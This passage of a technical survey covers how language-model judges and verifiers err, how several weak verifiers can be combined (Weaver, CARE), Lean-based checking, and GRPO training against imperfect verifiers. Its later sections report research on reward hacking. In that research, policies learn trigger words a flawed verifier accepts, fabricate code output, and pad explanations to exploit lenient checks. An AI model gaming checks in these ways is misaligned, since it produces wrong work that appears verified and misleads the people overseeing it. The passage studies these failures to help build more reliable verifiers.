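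Where errors are easy to catch, a small generator with a good judge can nearly match a larger generator with the same judge. For example, on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the generators Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 when GPT-4o was the judge.

### Order, length and style

When a judge compares two answers side by side, it may favour the first or the second because of its position. A developer can detect this by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the first round of comparisons in a ring, so that each candidate appears once in each position. A constant preference for one position then cancels out on average, though it can still decide a single close comparison.

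Judges can also favour longer responses, which is why Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic to 150 words. This bias is hard to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

Wording affects some reward models more than others. Razin and colleagues compared standard reward models with implicit ones, which score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. They trained both kinds on the same preferences and tested them on paraphrased and translated answers. The implicit models were less accurate on these answers, because raising the probability of one wording may not raise that of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the standard ones or better.

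A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are often right. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which judging worked particularly well when the judge and the generator came from different model families. A preference for familiar style could explain this, but so, more simply, could related models sharing the same gaps in knowledge and missing the same mistakes.

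Gupta and Joshi also cite Zhao and colleagues, who showed that some judges accept answers with no content and that larger judges are not reliably safer.

### Getting more from one judge

#### Longer reasoning

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict does better mainly on difficult cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, beat the related DeepSeek-V3 by 0.4 points on VerifyBench's standard set and by 6.9 points on the hard set. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the comparison is rough. The reasoning takes extra compute on every answer, including the many easy ones where it hardly helps.

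#### Finer scores

A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same mark. Suppose that for one answer it assigns a 60% probability to a mark of 4 and 40% to a 5, and for another it assigns 90% and 10%. It would normally output 4 for both. Kwok and colleagues instead average all possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.4 and 4.1. They also widen the scale to 20 marks.

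One test used Terminal-Bench V2, where agents carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Ordinary marks produced ties in 26.7% of the comparisons, and averaged marks produced none.

The gain came from breaking ties, as one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query shows. In 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge preferred the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaged marks on the 20-point scale, it preferred the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with a coin toss would have made it right about 56 times, so the real improvement was from 56 to 77. The ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt, which would matter to a developer who can leave a case undecided.

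#### Repeated votes and separate criteria

Asking the judge the same question 16 times and averaging the scores raised its accuracy in such comparisons from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging removes random variation between runs but not mistakes the judge makes every time, so extra runs soon help less. A single run with averaged marks did as well as 16 runs of the ordinary judge.

Kwok and colleagues also split the question into three criteria: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with all three together.

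In the final test, the judge chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. A typical attempt succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1%. The judge's choices succeeded on 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 points out of a possible 9, or about three tasks in a benchmark of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, where it chose among one attempt from each of three models, the judge gained 2.1 points out of a possible 8.3.

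This method requires many calls to the judge. Scoring three criteria eight times each takes 24 calls per comparison. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, or 4,560 calls. The researchers reduce this by comparing each candidate only with a few leaders from the first round. With three leaders, that takes 74 comparisons, or 1,776 calls, which is affordable only if the judge is much cheaper to run than the generator.

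### When no stronger judge exists

A developer with the most capable model available has no better model to judge it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (*VeriHarness*, October 2026) tested this case by having Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each judge its own work. The tasks came from five benchmarks of office work, such as writing a banking memo or completing a spreadsheet from a folder of files. Each model made ten attempts per task and had no reference answers or grading rubrics.

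The attempts often agreed on something false. On APEX-Agents, one of the benchmarks, 34% of the values shared by all ten of Opus's attempts were wrong. Where the attempts differed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Majority voting and having the model pick the best attempt improved results only modestly.

Zhang and colleagues had the judge look for evidence instead. One part of their system examines where the attempts differ, and another looks for reasons to doubt the points on which they agree. In their example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million. The judge opens the version history, finds that the first two relied on a draft, and settles on 120 million. It then checks the currency, which is the same in all three reports, and finds that it should be euros.

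Choosing an attempt this way raised the average score by 4.1 points for Opus and 4.4 for Gemini. When the judge also corrected the chosen attempt, the gains rose to 6.4 and 6.2 points. A judge with the same access to the files but without the set procedure and written checklists achieved only about half the gain from selection. On two of the five benchmarks, judges with rubrics assigned the final grades, so some of the improvement may reflect those judges' errors.

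The method works because the files contain facts the generator missed. It would help much less with a strategy memo whose quality depends on next year's market.

### Does judging take less ability than generating?

People who hope that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one assume that judging an answer takes less ability than producing one. The judge has a finished answer to examine and can reject it after finding one clear mistake.

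Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through networks supports this, and they also proved why such a result is possible. An implicit reward model only has to make right answers more probable relative to wrong ones than they were before. A correct route with a probability of one in a trillion can become a hundred times more probable and get a high score, yet the model will almost never write it. However, the model in the experiment learned from routes already labelled right or wrong, and nobody has such labels for work that people can't check.

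Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved the results of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, but it was given the commands each agent had typed and the resulting output. It could therefore detect an error message without being able to do the task.

Without such evidence, a judge may end up solving the problem itself. The judges in the study by Zhou and colleagues tended to work out their own answers, and their accuracy largely followed their ability to solve the problems. Zhou and colleagues also cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a judge's performance varied significantly with whether it could answer the question itself. A judge given a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, but someone else must already have solved it.

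Before relying on a judge, a developer can have it attempt a sample of the questions without seeing the generator's answers. If the judge can't solve them, and the answers contain nothing it can check separately, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. The developer also needs to test the judge on mistakes made by the generator it will supervise, because a judge that detects most of an older model's mistakes may detect fewer of this generator's.

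## Combining several weak verifiers

A developer who can't find one reliable judge can combine the verdicts of several unreliable ones. This helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three judges, or one judge three times

Suppose that 30% of a generator's answers are right, and that three judges each accept 80% of right answers (a TPR of 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (an FPR of 0.3). One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the chance from 30% to 53%. If the judges' errors are independent, each further acceptance multiplies the odds by the same factor, and three acceptances raise the chance to 89%. If the judges always agree, the other two verdicts add no information and the chance stays at 53%.

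Judges' errors are independent if, once we know whether an answer is right, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Good judges with independent errors still agree often, because they all tend to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

If the three judges' errors are independent, requiring all three to accept lets through 51% of right answers and 2.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote lets through 90% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, and an answer that passes it has only a 64% chance of being right.

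Both rules treat the judges as equals, which loses information when the judges differ. Suppose a stricter judge, with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.05, replaces one of the three. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 10, but its rejection only roughly halves them, because it also rejects half of the right answers. A majority vote accepts any answer that two judges accept, but the answer has a 77% chance of being right if the strict judge is one of those two, and a 62% chance if the strict judge rejects it.

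Bayes' rule gives these figures by multiplying the starting odds by one factor for each verdict. To use it, a developer has to know every judge's TPR and FPR, which normally takes a large set of labelled answers.

### How Weaver works

Saad-Falcon and colleagues designed Weaver to estimate these rates with very few labels. It adapts weak supervision, a family of statistical methods that label data by combining many unreliable sources. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open reward models and language-model judges scored every answer.

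#### From scores to votes

One reward model's scores may run from −4 to 12 and another's from 0 to 1. Weaver rescales each verifier's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which turns a 6 from the first model into 0.625. It then counts every score above a threshold as a vote to accept. It sets the threshold using labels for about 1% of the benchmark's questions.

Votes are easier to compare than scores, since a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different verifiers, but votes contain less information. The researchers used labels to train a weighted combination of the verifiers, which was 2.9 to 6.4 points more accurate with the original scores than with votes.

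#### Dropping poor verifiers

A verifier that accepts almost everything, or almost nothing, usually adds more noise than information. If Weaver estimates from the labelled questions that between 20% and 80% of answers are right, it drops any verifier whose acceptance rate falls outside that range. If fewer than 20% are right, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80%, and if more than 80% are right, it drops only those that accept fewer than 20%. In one comparison, removing verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

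#### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Let π be the share of answers that are right, which Weaver estimates from the labelled set. For any verifier i,

P(i accepts) = π·TPRᵢ + (1 − π)·FPRᵢ.

If verifiers i and j are conditionally independent, then also

P(i and j both accept) = π·TPRᵢ·TPRⱼ + (1 − π)·FPRᵢ·FPRⱼ.

A program can count how often each verifier accepts an answer, and how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer, without knowing which answers are right. Weaver then searches for the TPRs and FPRs that best fit these counts for all the verifiers together.

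Some algebra shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Two verifiers that voted at random would both accept an answer with a probability equal to the product of their acceptance rates. Subtracting this product from the second equation leaves

excess agreement = π(1 − π)·Jᵢ·Jⱼ,

where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. Under conditional independence, then, two verifiers agree more than chance would predict only if both can tell right answers from wrong ones.

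In the opening example, each judge accepts 45% of answers, so two judges voting at random would both accept 20.25%, but they both accept 25.5%. Dividing the excess of 0.0525 by 0.3 × 0.7 gives J² = 0.25, so J is 0.5. Together with the 45% acceptance rate, this recovers the TPR of 0.8 and the FPR of 0.3. If the three judges differ in quality, the three pairs of judges provide enough equations to find each judge's J.

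The square root could also be −0.5. Judges that were usually wrong would agree with one another as often as judges that were usually right, so counting agreements can't distinguish the two. Weaver therefore has to assume that most of its verifiers do better than chance, which is another reason to drop the poor ones.

#### Weighting the votes

Weaver puts the estimates into Bayes' rule:

P(right, given the votes) = π·R / (π·R + (1 − π)·W).

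R is the probability of the verifiers' votes if the answer is right, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual votes. W is the same product if the answer is wrong. Weaver selects the answer with the highest result. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes conditional independence, so the method makes that assumption twice.

### What Weaver achieved

The table gives the share of questions for which each method selected a right answer. The two MMLU sets are multiple-choice exams. (The GPQA figures differ slightly from those in the blog post on the same work.)

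| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The average generation-verification gap was 19.7 points with a majority vote and 4.2 points with Weaver. Weaver's average score was also one point higher than that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which answered each question once.

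The gap between Weaver and an oracle was much larger with smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote and 97.4% for the oracle. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice sets probably inflate the oracle's figure.

The weighting's share of the gain is less clear. In the main comparison, averaging the scores of ten reward models that rank highly on a public leaderboard gave only 69.1%. But in a later experiment in the same paper, a plain average of verifier scores reached 85.3% over the four benchmarks, compared with 87.9% for Weaver. If that average covered the same verifiers, most of the gain came from using many verifiers, and the weighting added 2.6 points.

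Combining different verifiers helped more than querying the same one repeatedly. The best single reward model selected a right answer for 58.4% of GPQA questions. Querying it five times with different wording lowered the score to 55.3%, while combining the five best reward models raised it to 64.1%. On MATH500, the best reward model alone reached 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver, but a developer would need labels to identify that model.

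#### Labels

Weaver makes good use of a few labels. A standard weighted combination trained on 1% of the data reached only 55.9% on GPQA. But the paper's results are inconsistent on how many labels Weaver needs. In one test, labelling 1% of the questions gave an average of 84.5%, and it took 5% to reach 87.5%. In another, 1% was enough for 87.5%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 79.0% in one test and 87.7% in another. A developer with ten labelled questions therefore can't be sure of getting the paper's headline result.

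The researchers also tried fitting separate versions of Weaver to easy and hard questions. They sorted each question by the share of its answers that were actually correct, which a developer wouldn't know. Using separate versions and better-tuned thresholds raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8% with the smaller models and from 87.7% to 88.7% with the larger ones. The paper lists the 87.7% as a result without grouping, so that figure doesn't seem to depend on this extra information.

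#### Computation

With 33 verifiers and 100 answers, Weaver makes 3,300 evaluations per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's final probabilities. They report that it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and saved 99.97% of the computation. Yet the costs they give per question, 35.35 exaFLOPs for Weaver and 1.01 for the small model, imply a saving of 97%. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.)

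Both figures could be right if the 1.01 exaFLOPs include generating the answers. According to the paper, the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute used for generation, so checking alone would take about 99.98% less compute. A developer also needs compute for generation, so the 97% figure is more useful.

The small model is also specialized to the kind of task it was trained on. The researchers trained it on Weaver's results for 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on only 5%, it averaged 68.4%, the same as taking the first answer. A developer with a new kind of task would have to run the full set of verifiers on many questions before the small model could replace them.

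All four benchmarks have short answers that a program can compare with a key, so the results don't show how well Weaver would choose among essays or research papers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer generators may make mistakes that are harder for every verifier in the set to catch.

### When judges share mistakes

Suppose the three judges in the opening example always give the same verdict as each other on a fifth of the answers and vote independently on the rest. Each still has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, but any two of them now both accept 29.4% of answers instead of 25.5%. Weaver's equations count the extra agreement as skill. They yield a TPR of 0.91 and an FPR of 0.25 for each judge, and a 95% chance that an answer accepted by all three is right, when the true chance is 75%. Shared mistakes make the judges' agreement less informative and also make the judges look more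 accurate than they are.

Accurate verifiers' scores should correlate, since they all give right answers higher scores. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between their verifiers' scores and take this as a sign of diversity. But such a low average suggests that many of the verifiers barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it doesn't show that the accurate ones make independent mistakes. The researchers attribute the shrinking benefit of additional verifiers to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

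#### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly measured the mistakes that models share. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for

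n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent judges. For these nine, n is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent.

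Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered n to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered n, to 1.94. Kohli suggests that the judges reasoned in similar ways and so reached the same wrong conclusions.

People often disagreed about the items, so when all nine models differed from the human majority, the error they appear to share may be a defensible reading. But Kohli found almost the same result, an n of 1.99, on paired answers with a fixed correct choice. On those, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

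A newer study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), found less dependence on average. Its ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

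#### Why Weaver still gained

Kohli also tried weighting the judges, including by a standard method that estimates error rates without labels. The stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. On the main set of items, the judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain by trusting one more than another. Weaver's gains were large, but its verifiers differed much more in quality, with individual success rates up to 37.5 points apart.

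The tasks also differed. Weaver only has to rank answers to the same question, while Kohli's judges had to get each item right on its own. A bias that raises the scores of all the answers to a question equally doesn't change which one Weaver selects. If every verifier scores chemistry answers too high, for example, the best answer to a chemistry question can still rank first.

### Separating quality from shared bias

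Weaver's equations assume that correctness is the only reason for verifiers to agree. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for other reasons, such as many judges' shared preference for long answers. It treats each judge's score as the result of an answer's true quality and one or more hidden biases, and tries to separate quality from bias without labels.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Each entry in this table measures how closely two judges move together once the other judges are taken into account. CARE splits it into two parts:

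inverse covariance = S − L.

S has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges, for example two that were built from the same model. L captures the few hidden factors that influence many judges at once. CARE then selects one factor to represent quality, normally the one behind the strongest shared variation, and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

This version, CARE-SVD, suits numerical scores, while a second version, CARE-Tensor, suits accept-or-reject verdicts. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups whose verdicts are roughly independent once quality and bias are known, then uses the pattern of verdicts across all three groups to separate quality from bias.

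Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges, none with more than 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical ratings. At best, its error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote, though only 9% lower than that of a plain average on the same data. On five of the six datasets of classifications and preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate.

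The best version of CARE varied between datasets. On one set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method at 69.5%, while CARE-SVD was the least accurate at 54.3%, well below a majority vote at 62.6%. Without labels to compare the versions, a developer could easily choose the less accurate one.

In the same tests, an earlier form of weak supervision, which assumes that verifiers' errors are independent, beat a majority vote on three of the six datasets and lost on the other three. On one of those three, it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the vote. Weaver makes the same assumption, but it also drops poor verifiers.

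The researchers also gave the judges answers with no content, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of them, depending on the wording. CARE-Tensor accepted none for two of the six wordings but 37% to 50% for the other four.

CARE's weak point is how it chooses which factor to treat as quality. If the judges all respond more strongly to length than to correctness, length will be the strongest shared factor, and CARE will reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this choice against a few human-rated answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend first using trusted examples to choose a voting method. Some information has to come from outside the panel, because analyzing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a mistake that they all make in the same way.

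### Bringing in Lean

Lean can provide that outside information for mathematical answers that somebody, or some model, can translate and prove.

#### Votes propose, proofs decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train a model without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program picks the most common final answer. Other software translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every attempt with that answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. The system needs only one check per problem, however many different answers the model gave.

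When the check fails, the method penalises the most common answer and favours the rest. Let α be the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, and c a setting for the strength of the penalty. If all the remaining attempts agree with one another, the rewards are

- −cα + cα² for the most common answer;
- cα² for the other answer.

If the remaining attempts disagree, the more popular answers among them get somewhat more reward and the less popular ones get less. The rewards for a problem always add up to zero.

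In the counting problem, six of the ten solutions ended in 53 and four in the correct answer, 47. The search finds no proof that the answer is 53, so each of the six wrong solutions receives −0.24c and each of the four right ones receives 0.36c. Training therefore moves the model towards 47, even though Lean never checks that answer.

The same rule does harm when the majority is right and the search fails. Suppose six solutions end in 47, and the software mistranslates the problem or can't find the proof. The right solutions then receive −0.24c and the wrong ones 0.36c. The training algorithm also rescales each group's rewards by their average and spread. As a result, the failed search pushes the model away from 47 exactly as hard as a proof would have pushed it towards 47, even though a failed search is often weak evidence and a proof is strong evidence if the translation is faithful.

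The results suggest that such mistakes weren't common enough to cancel the benefit. Chen and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. On mathematics benchmarks, JURY-RL did better than other methods that need no answer key, including majority voting and a language-model judge. Its accuracy on a single attempt was comparable to that of training with the correct answers, and its Pass@K was higher. Penalising unproved majorities may have raised Pass@K by keeping the model from settling on a single answer too early.

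#### Teaching a judge from Lean's verdicts

JURY-RL checks only final answers. To check the reasoning as well, *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language, then trains a language model to judge such proofs step by step. It labels a proof correct if the Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. The trained judge reads only the written proof, so it can assess proofs that nobody has translated into Lean.

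This could help with the shortage of good labels for process reward models. The step labels in PRM800K depend on people's judgments, many of which are wrong. In *LeanPRM*, the kernel checks the formal proof, and the main risk is instead that the reviewing model overlooks a difference between the formal and written versions. If the trained judge shares that model's blind spots, it will learn to accept the same mismatches.

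The experiments separate the effect of the labels from that of further training. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, each for 500 updates of 64 examples. One version learned from 10,264 proofs with Lean-based labels, each used about three times. Another learned from PRM800K, which has 70,502 training examples, so none was repeated. A third learned to solve mathematics problems instead of judging proofs, to test whether practice at solving is enough to make a good judge.

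In one of the tests, the judge gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. A judge that labeled 95% of steps correctly, with independent errors, would get credit for only about 60% of ten-step proofs. The comparison also includes the benchmarks Hard2Verify and ProcessBench. Results on outside material like this matter most for the method's purpose, because a judge that worked only on proofs like its training examples would add little to Lean.

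## Training against an imperfect verifier

Most training with verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the probability of that answer:

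advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

### One update with one mistake

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the counting problem. Two end in the right answer, 47, and six end in 53. The verifier accepts both right solutions and one wrong one. The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five gets about −0.77. The update therefore reinforces the accepted wrong solution as strongly as it does each right one.

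Without that mistake, the right solutions would get +1.73 and all six wrong ones −0.58. If the verifier had instead rejected one of the right solutions, the other would get +2.65, and the rejected one would get −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. This false negative mildly discourages one right solution and reinforces the other more strongly, whereas a false positive trains the model to repeat the error in a wrong solution.

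If the verifier accepts all eight solutions, or none, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

### Random errors

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and on nothing else about it. Right answers then earn an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and wrong ones an average equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at TPR − FPR, which is Youden's index, J. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the result that Rad, Filom and colleagues derive in *Rate or Fate?* (2026):

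average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/σ.

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. For a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time, an oracle verifier gives a difference of 2.31. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6 and gives 1.21, so the signal is about half as strong.

The sign of J determines whether training improves the policy. If J is positive, training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. If J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and accuracy changes only by chance. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

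Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran real tests on each program and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
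| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

A difference in σ may explain why the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 had different results. When right answers are rare, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers makes the rewards vary a lot, and GRPO divides by that variation. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 0.7 for this verifier and 1.6 for the one whose only errors are rejecting right answers. The comparison is rough because accuracy differs from problem to problem.

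#### Slower, or worse?

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad and colleagues, predicts that random verifier errors only slow training down. In its model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with an oracle verifier. The experiment couldn't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the problems, when every run with a noisy verifier was still behind the run with a clean one.

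The delay can also be very long. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many steps. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut takes ten times as many steps.

The prediction also fails if training includes a KL penalty, which developers often add to keep training stable by penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point towards the original model. The noise therefore lowers the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

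#### How much noise is tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, with a fixed probability. Without this noise, the model reached an average test score of 89.0%. With it, the model scored within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, within about 2 points at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

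These differences are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. The penalty for answers without a code block remained error-free, so some of the policy's improvement may have been in formatting.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error. It changes the sign of every advantage but not the size. At 20% noise, four updates in five go in the right direction and one goes equally far in the wrong direction, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing the results of individual answers, which mixed up right and wrong answers within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, this lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 for GLM4 9B, another open model, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 points for whole-group reversals. J was 0.8 in both cases,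 so J alone doesn't predict the loss. Most runs with individual reversals used only one or two random seeds.

Tolerance of reward noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

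### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, a policy gets a higher reward for using that word, and training makes the word more common. This is an example of reward hacking. Random errors don't have this effect because they don't consistently reward any particular behavior.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so they could add one defect at a time to a perfect verifier and still measure the policy's true accuracy at every step. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

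| Defect added to the verifier | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Random errors | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of typesetting formulas | delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapse |

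In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as it would with the perfect verifier. In a plateau, it improves but levels off below that accuracy. In a collapse, it loses accuracy it already had.

The systematic false negatives caused only delays because the policy could avoid them. When the verifier rejected right answers in English, it rejected nearly every right answer at first. Then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector, so both could earn rewards for correct sums. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't avoid the false negatives and can't learn from right answers in that subject.

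The plateau follows from the GRPO formula, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then had a reward of 1, so the advantages fell to zero and training stopped pushing the policy to become more precise.

#### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

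A policy that learned to write "Certainly" usually put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working. With "python" as the trigger, the policy began to write Python code and make up its output, since it couldn't run it. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier.

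Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from correct verdicts. In the group of eight solutions to the counting problem, correct verdicts give each right solution an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both right solutions and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.96, and rewarding it also rewards much of the right behaviour. If "python" appears only in three wrong solutions, its conditional advantage is −0.58, and rewarding it works against the right behaviour.

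The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could spread along with correct answers and also cause a plateau, while those with a negative one usually disappeared before doing any harm.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict the outcome. Even a verifier with a very low false positive rate can cause a collapse if the policy learns to produce the few wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In one comparison, a verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number on either side. A second accepted them on one side only, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training went worse with the second verifier, probably because it taught the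 policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

#### Can an audit predict the outcome?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming which of ten features, such as the user's role, had caused the program to allow or block a request. The researchers could calculate the true causes exactly. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features did not lower the reward. The policy learned to name seven or eight features when about three mattered. Its reward from this verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

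Before training, the researchers tested each verifier on explanations they had constructed themselves, some padded with irrelevant features. They recorded how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored too generously. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of outcome training would have, but not how large the damage would be.

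The two findings are compatible. Egashira and colleagues measured error rates on the policy's outputs at the start of training, which may contain few examples of the trick it later learns. Arunkumar and colleagues had already thought of the trick, so they included it in their audit. This kind of audit can't detect a trick that nobody has imagined, and it has so far worked only on one narrow task, with models of about four billion parameters.

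### Wrong keys and leaky tests

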